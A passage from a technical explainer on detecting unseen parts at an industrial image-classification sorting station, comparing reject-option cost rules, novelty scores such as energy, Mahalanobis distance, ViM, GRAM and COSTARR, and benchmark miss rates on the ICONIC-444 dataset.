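The rule is applied to each part separately, so it leaves out some of the value of noticing something new. If recognising the first spacer lets the plant remove the other 499, that review has saved far more than 10. The plant can allow for this by increasing the difference between ε₂ and ε₃, which lowers the cut-off.

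### Limits instead of costs

Many plants couldn't estimate these costs with confidence. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that errors and reviews may not have the same units. For example, a plant might measure errors in customer complaints and reviews in minutes of work. For known classes, the paper offers alternatives that limit either the average error cost or the share of inputs the system rejects.

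The 2023 paper on OOD detection offers two such alternatives for a mixture of known and unseen parts. Both minimise selective risk, which is the average error cost on the known parts the system accepts.

The first sets a maximum false-flag rate and a maximum miss rate. At the illustrative station, the plant might flag at most 1% of known parts, or 999 a day, and miss at most 30 of the 100 unseen ones. Among the rules that meet both limits, it would use the one with the lowest selective risk. The plant doesn't need to know π, because each limit applies to only one group of parts. But if the novelty score is too weak, no rule will meet both limits, and the plant will have to relax one of them or find a better score.

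The second keeps the limit on false flags but replaces the limit on misses with a minimum precision, which here means the share of accepted parts that are known. This does require π, and the target must be very strict when unseen parts are rare. A station that flags nothing already has a precision of 99.9%. If it accepts 95% of its known parts, a target of 99.95% still allows it to miss 47 of the 100 unseen parts.

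Both versions again lead to a rule that accepts an image if r(x) + μ·g(x) is below λ, but the limits now determine the weight μ and the threshold λ. Part of the proof is a swap. Suppose a rule accepts image A and flags image B, although A has the higher expected error cost and at least as high a likelihood ratio. The plant could accept more images like B and fewer like A while keeping the false-flag rate the same. The selective risk would fall and the miss rate wouldn't rise, so the original rule can't have been the best.

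Franc and colleagues used artificial data with known distributions to illustrate the value of combining the two terms. They required each rule to accept at least 70% of the known inputs and at most 20% of the OOD ones. A rule that used only r couldn't meet these limits. One that used only g did, but it mislabelled 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted. The best combination lowered this to 13.3%. The g-only rule and the combination both had an AUROC of 88%, so a plant that compared them by AUROC alone would have missed the difference in error rate.

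The gain was much smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a score based on the distance to similar training images gave an error rate of 0.665% among the accepted known images. Adding the softmax probability reduced the rate to 0.652%, or about one error fewer per 10,000 accepted images. The test was also lenient, because the system could flag 20% of the known images and the limit on misses was the highest miss rate of any method, so every method passed. The argument for using both terms therefore depends more on the derivation than on these results.

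All the versions require g(x), but a plant has no representative collection of the unseen parts it will receive to estimate it from. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from known parts alone without further assumptions. In practice, the plant has to use a novelty score in place of g(x), and the calculated cut-off of 4 can't be applied directly as a threshold on that score.

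### When guessing is the better policy

Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price per review by dividing the error costs that the reviews prevent by the number of reviews. Suppose the station uses the detector from the earlier example, which flags 4,995 known parts and 60 of the 100 unseen parts a day. At 0.05 each, the 5,055 reviews cost about 253. Assume also that the reviewers are always right and that the classifier mislabels 2% of the flagged known parts, the same as its overall rate. The reviews then prevent about 100 ordinary errors, which would have cost 100 in total, and the damage from the 60 unseen parts.

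If guessing on an unseen part costs 10, the reviews prevent 700 in damage a day and the station gains about 447, with a break-even price of 0.14 per review. If it costs 1, the reviews prevent only 160 and the station loses about 93 a day compared with guessing every time. The break-even price falls to 0.03, which is less than a review costs. The 5% false-flag rate comes from a research convention, not from the station's costs, so a stricter detector that flagged far fewer known parts might still save money.

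Singh and colleagues tested the principle on 15 datasets from areas such as lending, medicine and truck maintenance. When reviews were reasonably cheap, sending uncertain cases to a person had a lower expected cost than using cost-adjusted thresholds. The datasets were tables of measurements, not images, so the result supports the cost argument more than any particular break-even price for a factory.

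Guessing makes the most sense when someone will catch the error cheaply later. If workers at the next station pick up every flange by hand, they may notice a spacer and put it aside at a cost of 0.1. The cut-off for g then rises to about 800, where the part has a 44% chance of being unseen. If handling the spacer there costs no more than reviewing it, looking for novelty saves nothing. But the later check has to catch such parts, and a spacer that fits where a flange should go could also get through assembly unnoticed.

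Slow review raises both ε₁ and ε₃, because parts waiting in the side tray may hold up an order. With five types, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 20%, so the chance of error never exceeds 80%. If a review costs more than 80% as much as an error, Chow's rule never sends a part to review, however ambiguous it is.

Unreliable reviewers are a problem mainly because they overturn correct labels on known parts. The classifier may well be right about a known part, so review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more accurate by enough to cover the cost of review. At a cost of 0.05 per review, that means at least five percentage points, which is impossible when the classifier is already 99% accurate on known parts. On an unseen part, the classifier is always wrong, so with ε₂ = 10, review is worthwhile if reviewers recognise more than one in 200 such parts.

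A plant can also accept the label and save the image for someone to check later. This avoids the delay but lets the first spacer into the flange chute. The check can still help keep the other 499 out if it happens before they reach the belt.

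## How novelty scores are computed

A plant can't measure the likelihood ratio g(x) in the cost rule, so it uses a novelty score instead. Most of the common scores are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Many also need no examples of unseen parts. Krumpl and colleagues consider this especially valuable because such examples are often unavailable.

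The scores differ mainly in which stage of the classifier's calculation they use, from the intermediate layers to the final probabilities:

| Score | Input | A part looks unfamiliar when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | No known type is clearly ahead |
| Energy | Logits | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | The features are far from every type's average |
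| Nearest neighbours | Features | Few training images have similar features |
| ViM | Features and logits | The features lie in unusual directions or the logits are low |
| GRAM | Intermediate layers | Visual patterns occur together in a way that is unusual for the predicted type |
| Ensemble | Probabilities from several networks | The networks are unsure or disagree |
| Autoencoder | The image itself | A model of normal images reconstructs it badly |
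| COSTARR | Features, last-layer weights and logits | The features don't match the predicted type's average or its logit is low |

No single method is best on every task, as Krumpl and colleagues note, so it helps to know how each one tends to fail.

### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability, which wrongly ranks the gear (3.1%) as more novel than the spacer (1.0%).

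The energy score uses the logits instead:

E(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The sum in brackets is the denominator of the softmax. Its logarithm, the log-sum-exp, is always a little above the largest logit. It is 9.01 for the spacer's logits of 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 3.01 for the lowered set of 3, −2, −3, −4 and −5. The energies are therefore −9.01 and −3.01, although the softmax gives flange a probability of 99.0% in both cases.

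Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. For the two sets of logits, this gives 9 − 9.01 and 3 − 3.01, both −0.01. Known images tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between known and unseen parts.

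Energy helps only if unseen parts produce low logits. The gear has an energy of −6.03. If the spacer produced the lowered set of logits, a threshold of −5 would flag the spacer and accept the gear. With its original logits, the spacer has a lower energy than the gear, so it looks more familiar. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this failure for any unseen part with many familiar features.

On average, energy did better than softmax in Liu and colleagues' tests. The highest softmax probabilities for a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number were nearly equal, at 100% and 99%, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, energy cut the average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0% with 95% of known images accepted. The gain was less clear for photographs of textures, where the miss rate fell from 59.3% to 52.8% but the AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%.

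How well a score works also depends on the network. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared scores on several networks trained on ImageNet. The energy score lowered the average miss rate from 41.7% to 22.4% on one network but raised it from 68.0% to 78.4% on another. A plant therefore can't assume that energy is an improvement without testing it on its own classifier.

The same caution applies to methods that alter the features before computing a score. ReAct, one such method, caps unusually large feature values. Combined with the energy score, it raised the average AUROC from 78.5% to 84.5% on one of Wang and colleagues' networks. On another, the AUROC fell from 76.4% to 49.1%, which is no better than guessing.

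### Distance from the average known part

A network may have 512 features but only five logits, so many different sets of feature values produce the same logits. Wang and colleagues point out that scores based on logits or probabilities don't reflect these differences.

The best-known feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Engineers first run the training images through the network and average the features for each part type. They also compute a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a type and how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest type:

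D(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average for type c, and Σ is the covariance matrix. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

Suppose one feature responds to round outlines and another to fine parallel lines, which the network learned from screw threads. For flanges, the two features average 10 and 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The spacer has a grooved rim, and its values are 9 and 3. A flange lying at an angle has values of 7 and 1.5. Without the covariance matrix, the squared distance from the flange average is 5 for the spacer and 9.25 for the tilted flange. With the matrix, the squared distances are 16.25 and 3.25, so the spacer now counts as more novel than the tilted flange.

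The method assumes that each type's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If they don't, the shared covariance matrix can make a new part hard to detect. Suppose the parallel-line feature has a standard deviation of 2 for both kinds of screw and 0.5 for the other three types. If each type has the same number of training images, the shared variance is 1.75. The spacer's distance drops to 2.54 and the tilted flange's to 2.39, so the score barely separates them.

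In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found this kind of mismatch in real networks. An ImageNet classifier with 87.1% accuracy missed 58.2% of the photographs in NINCO, a collection chosen to contain no ImageNet classes, while a classifier with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31.3%. The first classifier's feature lists varied in overall length far more than the Gaussian assumption allows, and images with short feature lists got small distances whether or not they showed a known class.

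Plain black or single-colour images often activate few features, so their Mahalanobis distance can be small even when they are unfamiliar. An inspection station with a failed lamp might produce such images. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the averages and the covariance matrix. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks.

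The Mahalanobis distance is also weak at detecting near-OOD inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes subtracting a second distance, computed from the mean and covariance of all training images. This removes much of what makes an image unusual in general, so the score mostly reflects how poorly the image fits its nearest class. This relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC by up to 15 percentage points, with the largest gain on genetic sequences.

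*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix. The average AUROC on near-OOD images rose from 68.8% to 79.8%, but 79.8% means the scores of known and unfamiliar images still overlapped a lot.

Lee and colleagues' full method also combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image to bring it closer to the nearest class. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers, the basic distance missed 45.5% of them and the full method missed 3.6%. But Sastry and Oore (2019) object in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* that the combination needs OOD examples for tuning. And when Wang and colleagues added earlier layers on one ImageNet network, the average AUROC fell from 86.6% to 56%. Most later work uses only the features just before the logits.

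### Distance from similar training images

A plant can avoid assumptions about the shape of each class by comparing the new part with individual training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the features of the training images after dividing each list by its length. They do the same for the new image and measure its distance to every stored list. The novelty score is the distance to the k-th closest:

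r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = f/‖f‖

With k = 50, an image has a low score only if at least 50 training images resemble it, so one mislabelled training image can't make a new part look familiar. But k also has to be small enough for the rarer known parts. If the training set includes only 30 images of rusty gears, the 50th neighbour of a rusty gear is never another rusty gear, and the gear's score may be too high.

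In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, dividing by the length lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points. They explain that known images had longer feature lists than unfamiliar ones, so the distances between known images were large as well. Müller and Hein found that this difference in length doesn't occur in every network, so a plant shouldn't use length alone as a novelty score.

Searching a large set of stored images to compute a novelty score takes time, but a small sample can be enough. Classifying and scoring an image took 10.3 milliseconds when the search covered all the ImageNet training images. With a random 1% of them, it took 7.0 milliseconds, the same as with the softmax score, and the miss rate hardly changed.

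The score's accuracy depends on the network's features. With an ordinary ImageNet network, the score missed 10.9% of texture photographs but 78.2% of photographs of places. Contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together, lowered the average miss rate over four OOD datasets from 54.7% to 38.5%. With a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the score still missed 38.8% of the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100.

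Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, also found that the choice of network matters when detecting unknown objects in road scenes. The log-sum-exp worked better than nearest neighbours on both datasets with an older type of network, but nearest neighbours were far ahead with a newer one. Rescaling the two scores and adding them usually gave the best result. They also note that nearest neighbours suit industrial inspection because objects pass the camera under similar conditions, so normal images vary little.

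### ViM: features in unusual directions

Galesso and colleagues sum two independent scores. ViM (virtual-logit matching) does something similar by appending an artificial "none of these" logit to the real ones.

A network may have 512 features, but they don't vary freely among known parts. Most of the variation in the training images lies along certain directions, which engineers can find with principal component analysis. They split each new feature list into the portion along these directions and the remainder, called the residual. The residual's length, ‖r‖, is usually small for known parts.

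The residual and the logits have different scales. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the residual by a constant, α, which is the average largest logit in the training images divided by their average residual. The result joins the softmax as an extra logit, and its probability is the novelty score:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the station's training images have an average largest logit of 7 and an average residual of 1.4, so α is 5. The spacer has a residual of 2.2, so its extra logit is 11 and its ViM score is 88.0%. A trained "other" class with a logit of 11 would give the same probability, but training it would require pictures of other objects, which ViM doesn't need. The gear has a residual of 1.2, so its extra logit is 6 and its score is 49.2%. Known parts normally score near 50% because α puts the extra logit on the same scale as the largest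 real one, so a threshold of 50% would flag many of them.

ViM ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ + E(x), which adds a residual term to the energy score. This sum is 1.99 for the spacer and −0.03 for the gear. The spacer's low energy reduces its score, but its large residual raises it by more.

On one ImageNet network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for energy alone. It ranked only third on iNaturalist, a set of natural species photographs. These images had the smallest average residual of the four OOD datasets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM gains less on such images and that the quality of the original features limits its performance. A new screw variant might cause the same problem, since it could differ from the known screws mainly along feature directions in which they already vary.

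### GRAM: patterns that occur together

Sastry and Oore look for differences in earlier layers, before the network has condensed the image into features. Each layer has many channels, which are grids that each record where one visual pattern occurs. Their method, often called GRAM, compares two channels by multiplying their values at each position and adding the products. The total is high when both patterns are strong in the same places. A Gram matrix holds these totals for every pair of channels in a layer.

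For each known type, engineers record the lowest and highest value of every total among the training images. When a new part arrives, the network first predicts its type, and the method then checks each total v against the range for that type:

- inside the range, the deviation is 0;
- below it, the deviation is (min − v)/|min|;
- above it, the deviation is (v − max)/|max|.

Suppose the total for round edges and parallel lines ranges from 20 to 50 among flanges. If the network labels the spacer a flange and the spacer's total is 80, the deviation is (80 − 50)/50, or 0.6. The method adds the deviations within each layer and divides the sum by that layer's average on held-out known images, so that large layers don't dominate. The novelty score is the sum of these normalized values over all layers. Sastry and Oore also repeat the calculation with the channel values raised to powers of up to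 10, which gives more weight to the strongest patterns.

The method works well on far OOD inputs. For one CIFAR-10 network, it missed 2.4% of house numbers, while the softmax score missed 49.5%. But Sastry and Oore state that it does not perform well on near OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 images. They found the earlier layers most useful, and these layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Two screws with the same finish and thread may hardly differ in those patterns.

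The stored ranges also depend on extreme values, so one training image with glare could widen a range enough to hide a later deviation. New lighting might push many known parts outside their ranges and cause false flags.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble compares the outputs of several networks. Engineers train the same design several times on the same images, with random starting weights and a random image order, so each network ends up with different weights. For a new part, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities.

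Thuy and Benoit measure the ensemble's uncertainty with entropy, which for probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

The entropy is 0 if one type has a probability of 100%. With five types, it reaches its maximum of 2.32 when each has 20%. The total uncertainty of an ensemble then splits into two parts:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
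- within-network uncertainty = the average of the networks' separate entropies;
- disagreement = total uncertainty − within-network uncertainty.

Researchers call the within-network part aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic. An ensemble of eight networks at the illustrative station might give these results:

| Part | Networks' probabilities | Total | Within networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
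| Screw that could be M14 or M20 | All eight: 50% for each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Spacer, networks split | Four: 100% flange; four: 100% gear | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Spacer, networks agree | All eight: 99% flange, 1% gear | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The screw and the first spacer have the same total, but the split shows that the screw is ambiguous and the spacer is probably novel. The last row shows the typical failure. If all eight networks have learned the same features from flanges, they can make the same confident mistake.

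### An early test on industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit ran an early test of ensembles as novelty detectors for industrial parts, using images of truck-cabin parts rendered from 3D design files with varying camera angles and lighting. The five known types supplied 5,100 training, 900 validation and 1,500 test images, and the ten unseen types supplied another 3,000 test images. The researchers reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale and trained LeNet-5, a small classifier with about 81,000 weights.

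A single network labelled 97.7% of the known test parts correctly, and a deep ensemble of eight labelled 98.5% correctly. They differed more on unseen parts, where the most common total uncertainty was about 0.95 for the ensemble but close to 0 for the single network. The single network was therefore often almost certain of a wrong answer.

The researchers then mixed the known and unseen test images and accepted only those with a total uncertainty below a threshold. At low thresholds, about 45% of the single network's labels for accepted images were correct, compared with about 65% of the ensemble's. These figures are low partly because most of the test images show unseen parts.

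A rough calculation can remove the effect of this mixture if nearly all the accepted known images had the right label. In that case, 45% accuracy means the single network accepted about 122 unseen images for every 100 known ones. The test set contained 200 unseen images for every 100 known ones, so an unseen image was about 61% as likely to be accepted as a known one, compared with about 27% for the ensemble. The ensemble of eight networks was clearly better than the single network, but even the images it was most certain about included many unseen parts.

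A deep ensemble of eight takes eight times as long to train and run as a single network and needs eight times the memory. The batch ensemble reduces this cost by sharing most of the weights. In each layer, all the members use the same weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it element by element by a matrix made from two short lists, rᵢ and sᵢ:

Wᵢ = W ⊙ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs has 5,000 weights. Ensemble members share these weights, and each member adds 150 numbers of its own. Eight members therefore need 6,200 numbers for this layer, whereas eight separate networks would need 40,000.

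In Thuy and Benoit's test, the batch ensemble took 1.85 times as long to train as a single network, ran about 50% slower and stored about 10% more parameters. It labelled 98.65% of the known parts correctly, and its accuracy on accepted images was higher than the deep ensemble's at every threshold. Two other low-compute designs were less accurate on known parts than the single network. One saved copies of a single network at different stages of training, and the other trained several small networks inside one larger one.

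The experiment supports batch ensembles over single networks, but it doesn't show how well they would work on a real belt. Synthetic parts have no dirt, wear or damaged edges, which might also make the networks disagree about known parts. At 32 × 32 pixels, a groove or a screw thread may disappear. A station that uses larger images might detect some parts that couldn't be distinguished in this test, and it would probably use a much larger network too. Thuy and Benoit recommend further tests with more part types and real images.

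They also flagged parts by total uncertainty, so their accuracy curves don't show whether disagreement alone would have detected unseen parts better. They didn't compare the ensembles with Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or the other feature-based scores.

### A separate gate in front of the classifier

Scores taken from the classifier can't reveal the spacer's groove if the classifier has no feature for it. A plant can instead build a gate, a separate model that only checks whether an image looks normal and passes accepted images to the classifier.

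*Deep-learning-based out-of-distribution data detection in visual inspection images* (2023), a study from Chalmers University of Technology, tests out-of-distribution detection for safety-critical industries such as aerospace. It uses an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce the image it is given. The researchers added artificial defects to some images of accepted surfaces and trained the network to reproduce the clean versions. Without this step, the network could learn to copy everything, including defects. The novelty score is based on the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and the system can send suspicious images to a person.

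On a public surface-defect image dataset, the gate had a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 99%. If defects count as positives, as they usually do in inspection, the gate found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of normal images. The study tested surface defects, so these rates may not apply to undamaged parts of a new type.

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, doesn't need training on the plant's images at all. It uses a network already trained on ImageNet and divides each normal image into small overlapping patches. It takes features from the middle layers for each patch and stores a selection of them in a memory bank. For a new image, it finds the closest stored match for each patch:

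s(x) = max over patches of (min distance to a stored patch)

PatchCore scores an image by the largest distance between any of its patches and the closest stored patch. One strange patch is therefore enough to flag the whole image, which helps it detect small scratches. The full score also increases this distance if the closest stored patch is itself unusual. On MVTec, a dataset of industrial defect images, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.6%.

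That result is for finding defects on one known product at a time, while the sorting station needs to detect unseen parts among many known types. A longer version of a known screw has the same head, thread and tip, so every patch may have a close match in the memory bank. A chipped gear is likely to trigger a flag even though its type is known. This is useful if the plant also wants to find defects, but it adds to the reviewers' work if the plant only wants to find unseen parts.

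Thuy and Benoit favour scores from the classifier over separate gates. They acknowledge that a gate is usually easier to deploy but argue that it often rejects the wrong images because it shares no information with the classifier. Their experiment doesn't test this claim. A plant could partly link the gate to the classifier by building one memory bank for each part type and using the classifier's label to choose between them. The spacer would then have to match flange patches, so any patches resembling a gear wouldn't help it pass.

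A gate makes the most sense when the plant can't change the classifier or access its features, or when the classifier has learned too little about the parts. The drawback is that the plant must run and maintain a second model.

### Information the classifier discards

Sometimes the network does have a feature for the groove but barely uses it. The flange class may give almost no weight to parallel lines because they don't help identify flanges, so the lines on the spacer's rim hardly affect its flange logit.

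*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that small weights help the classifier separate the known classes but also remove information that could reveal an unknown object. This may be why the common scores overlook unfamiliar features, as the familiarity hypothesis claims they do.

COSTARR uses the features both before and after weighting. It takes the class with the largest logit and multiplies each feature by that class's weight, which gives a second list. It then joins the two lists and compares the result with the average joined list for correctly classified training images of that class. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

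S(x) = λ · ½(1 + cos(C, μ_C))

C is the joined list, μ_C is the class average, and λ is the largest logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high S means the image looks familiar, so the novelty score is −S.

Rabinowitz and colleagues compare photographs of one ImageNet class with unknown images that the network confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the photographs and 8.14 for the unknown images. The average COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

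A further test measured the overall accuracy of whole systems on known and unknown images, using a threshold chosen beforehand on other images. With NINCO as the unknown set, one network reached 69.3% accuracy with COSTARR, 67.5% with the softmax score and 62.3% with PostMax, the previous leading method. On another network, COSTARR and PostMax were almost equal, at 75.6% and 75.5%. COSTARR was best on all five networks in the main test, though often by a small margin.

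Separate tests of the components give only modest support for joining the two lists. These tests used a different summary score, for which higher is also better. On NINCO with the first network, the unweighted features alone scored 0.681, the weighted features alone 0.365, the joined lists 0.690, and the full method 0.699. Most of the benefit therefore came from the unweighted features, which Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also use.

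The tests used everyday photographs, and the researchers chose the thresholds using 10,000 pictures of unknown objects. A factory would need a substitute for those pictures or have to set the threshold from known parts alone. COSTARR relies on the classifier's first choice. If the classifier labels a known bracket "gear", the method compares the bracket with the average gear and is more likely to flag it. This would count as a false flag, but it would also catch the wrong label.

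## How many unseen parts the detectors miss on industrial images

Most of the results so far come from photographs of animals, scenes and household objects. Krumpl and colleagues instead tested 22 post-hoc novelty scores on images from an industrial sorting machine. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of the known items, the best score missed more than a third of the near-OOD items. When it was set to flag 1%, the best score missed more than half.

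### Sorting almonds, wheat and 324 kinds of food

Their dataset, ICONIC-444, contains over 3.1 million images of 444 object classes. Food accounts for 387 classes, and the rest are materials such as glass and stones. In the prototype machine, a vibrating conveyor separates the objects and feeds them onto a chute. A camera photographs them in free fall against a blue background, with each pixel covering 0.056 millimetres.

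The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. These precautions matter because some public OOD datasets contain known objects by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are. A check of 63,936 ICONIC images found only 25 with unexpected objects. The team also trained a classifier on the images with the objects hidden. It did no better than guessing, so the classes can't be identified from the backgrounds.

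There are four sorting tasks:

| Task | Known classes | Training images | Near OOD classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 almond products | 9,400 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 varieties | 83,200 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 seeds and kernels | 365,300 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 undamaged foods | 291,600 | 63 |

The near OOD items in each task are the food classes that the classifier hasn't learned. In the food-grade task, these are nut shells and damaged or substandard food, so the task resembles defect detection. The far OOD items in every task come from 51 non-food classes. Krumpl and colleagues added two groups that should be easy to detect: photographs from four public collections, and 25 kinds of artificial image, such as black frames and noise.

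The researchers trained two small networks, ResNet18 and a compact transformer, three times for each task. Average accuracy on known items ranged from 93.2% to 96.4%, and expected calibration error ranged from 0.4% to 4.8%. Many plants would accept a classifier with these figures, but the figures don't measure how it handles unseen items.

### Miss rates for near and far items

These miss rates are averages over the four tasks, both networks and all training runs:

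| Novelty score | Near OOD, 5% false flags (FPR95) | Near OOD, 1% false flags (FPR99) | Far OOD, 5% false flags (FPR95) | Far OOD, 1% false flags (FPR99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3% | 64.3% | 42.5% | 60.6% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 68.3% | 36.9% | 58.3% |
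| Energy | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 69.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

A detector that flagged items at random would miss 95% of the unseen ones if it flagged 5% of all items, and 99% if it flagged 1%. Even the softmax probability is therefore better than chance. But at the illustrative station, with 1% false flags and near OOD parts like these, it would miss 88 of the 100 unseen parts, and GRAM would miss 55.

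Scores that use features or intermediate layers did better than those that use only logits or probabilities. GRAM's lead on near OOD items is surprising because Sastry and Oore found it weak on such inputs. One likely reason is that "near" is a broad category here. In the almond task it ranges from peanuts to pasta, and many of these foods differ from almonds in texture, which GRAM detects well.

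Krumpl and colleagues also point out that the images all have the same background and lighting, so the known classes form tight groups in the network's features. This helps scores that compare an image with the training data. On ImageNet, however, methods that alter the features, such as ReAct, rank highest, so a plant that relied on an ImageNet ranking could choose a score that works poorly on its own images.

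At a 1% false-flag rate, GRAM caught all the public photographs and missed 2.4% of the artificial images. The softmax probability missed 75.8% of the photographs and 79.7% of the artificial images, so it might miss even a failed camera.

### Wood pellets among the almonds

Some of GRAM's failures are hard to explain. In the almond task with ResNet18 and 5% false flags, it missed 93.4% of rye flakes, 79.4% of blanched peanuts, and 31.6% of one class of glass shards, which have a similar outline to almond shells. Krumpl and colleagues find these mistakes understandable. But GRAM also missed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which a person would easily tell from almonds.

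GRAM may miss the pellets because it adds up visual patterns over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where they occur. If a pellet's surface produces totals similar to an almond's, its different shape may hardly affect the score.

These are some of the worst classes, so they don't represent GRAM's usual performance. Still, a food producer worried about cigarette ends needs to test its detector on them, because an average over 51 kinds of foreign object could look acceptable even if the detector missed most cigarette ends.

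### How a high AUROC can hide misses

ViM had an AUROC of 93.6% on far OOD items, yet it missed 56.6% of them when its threshold was set to allow 1% false flags. This is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, not just those with few false flags.

Suppose 2% of the known parts at the station are so dirty that they score higher than every unseen part, and the rest score lower than every unseen part. The AUROC is then 98%. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of known parts catches every unseen part, but one that wrongly flags only 1% lies among the scores of the dirty parts and misses every unseen part.

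The ICONIC results include a milder case, in which the method with the higher AUROC missed more OOD items. OpenMax, an older open-set method, had the second-highest AUROC on near OOD items, at 86.5%, compared with 83.0% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. But at a 1% false-flag rate, OpenMax missed 80.2% of these items, while the relative Mahalanobis distance missed 64.3%.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) found the same problem in defect detection. It measured how many good parts a detector can clear while missing no more than 2% of the bad ones. On VAD, a dataset of one product with more than 20 types of real defect, PatchCore had a higher AUROC than another detector, MSFlow (88.0% versus 84.4%), but cleared fewer of the good parts (16.5% versus 26.6%).

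### How well the ICONIC results apply to other plants

Machined parts of one type look nearly identical, whereas grain and nuts vary naturally, so an unseen part could be easier to notice among machined parts. But a new screw variant may resemble a known screw more closely than a peanut resembles an almond. ICONIC-444 contains too few standardised products to show which effect is stronger.

Miss rates also varied widely around the averages. GRAM's miss rate on near OOD items had a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points across tasks, networks and training runs. GRAM did much better with ResNet18 than with the transformer. In tests on the almond task, image noise and a smaller training set generally made detection worse. A plant with a dusty camera or few training images might therefore do worse than these averages.

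Krumpl and colleagues tuned some of the scores, but not GRAM, on images from six non-food classes. A plant without examples of foreign objects couldn't tune them this way.

Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kestreleye, a company in this field that provided the core infrastructure for the project. The dataset is public, so other researchers can check the results. The paper also reports poor results for ATS, a score that all three authors helped develop, which missed 66.3% of near OOD items at a 5% false-flag rate.

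### Why images of known parts are not enough

A better score might lower these miss rates, but Franc and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any method can learn from known parts alone. They measure a rule by its risk, which combines errors on accepted known parts with missed unseen parts:

R = (1 − α) · selective risk + α · miss rate

The plant chooses the weight α and the largest false-flag rate it will tolerate. A method succeeds if, given enough labelled images of known parts, it almost always finds a rule that comes as close as desired to the lowest possible risk and to the false-flag limit. It must do this for every possible mix of known and unseen parts. Franc and colleagues prove that no method succeeds unless it has only one acceptance rule to choose from.

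For example, suppose 1% of the station's known parts are worn flanges that look exactly like spacers, and another 1% are scratched screws that look exactly like a new, longer screw. The station may flag at most 1% of known parts, and avoiding misses is the main goal. If all the unseen parts are spacers, it should flag everything that looks like a spacer; if they are all long screws, it should flag everything that looks like a long screw. Each rule would catch every unseen part in its own case.

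The training images are the same in both cases, so a method that learns only from them produces the same rule for both. If that rule flags 70% of the images that look like worn flanges, it can flag only 30% of those that look like scratched screws. Whatever the split, it misses at least half of the unseen parts in one of the two cases. More photographs of known parts wouldn't help, because they don't show which unseen parts will arrive.

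Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, because it concerns success in every possible case and a plant only needs success with the parts it receives. All the common scores in effect assume something about the unseen parts among them, such as that their features lie far from those of known parts. GRAM's perfect result on the public photographs shows how well a score can work when its assumption holds.

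### Unusual parts and unseen parts

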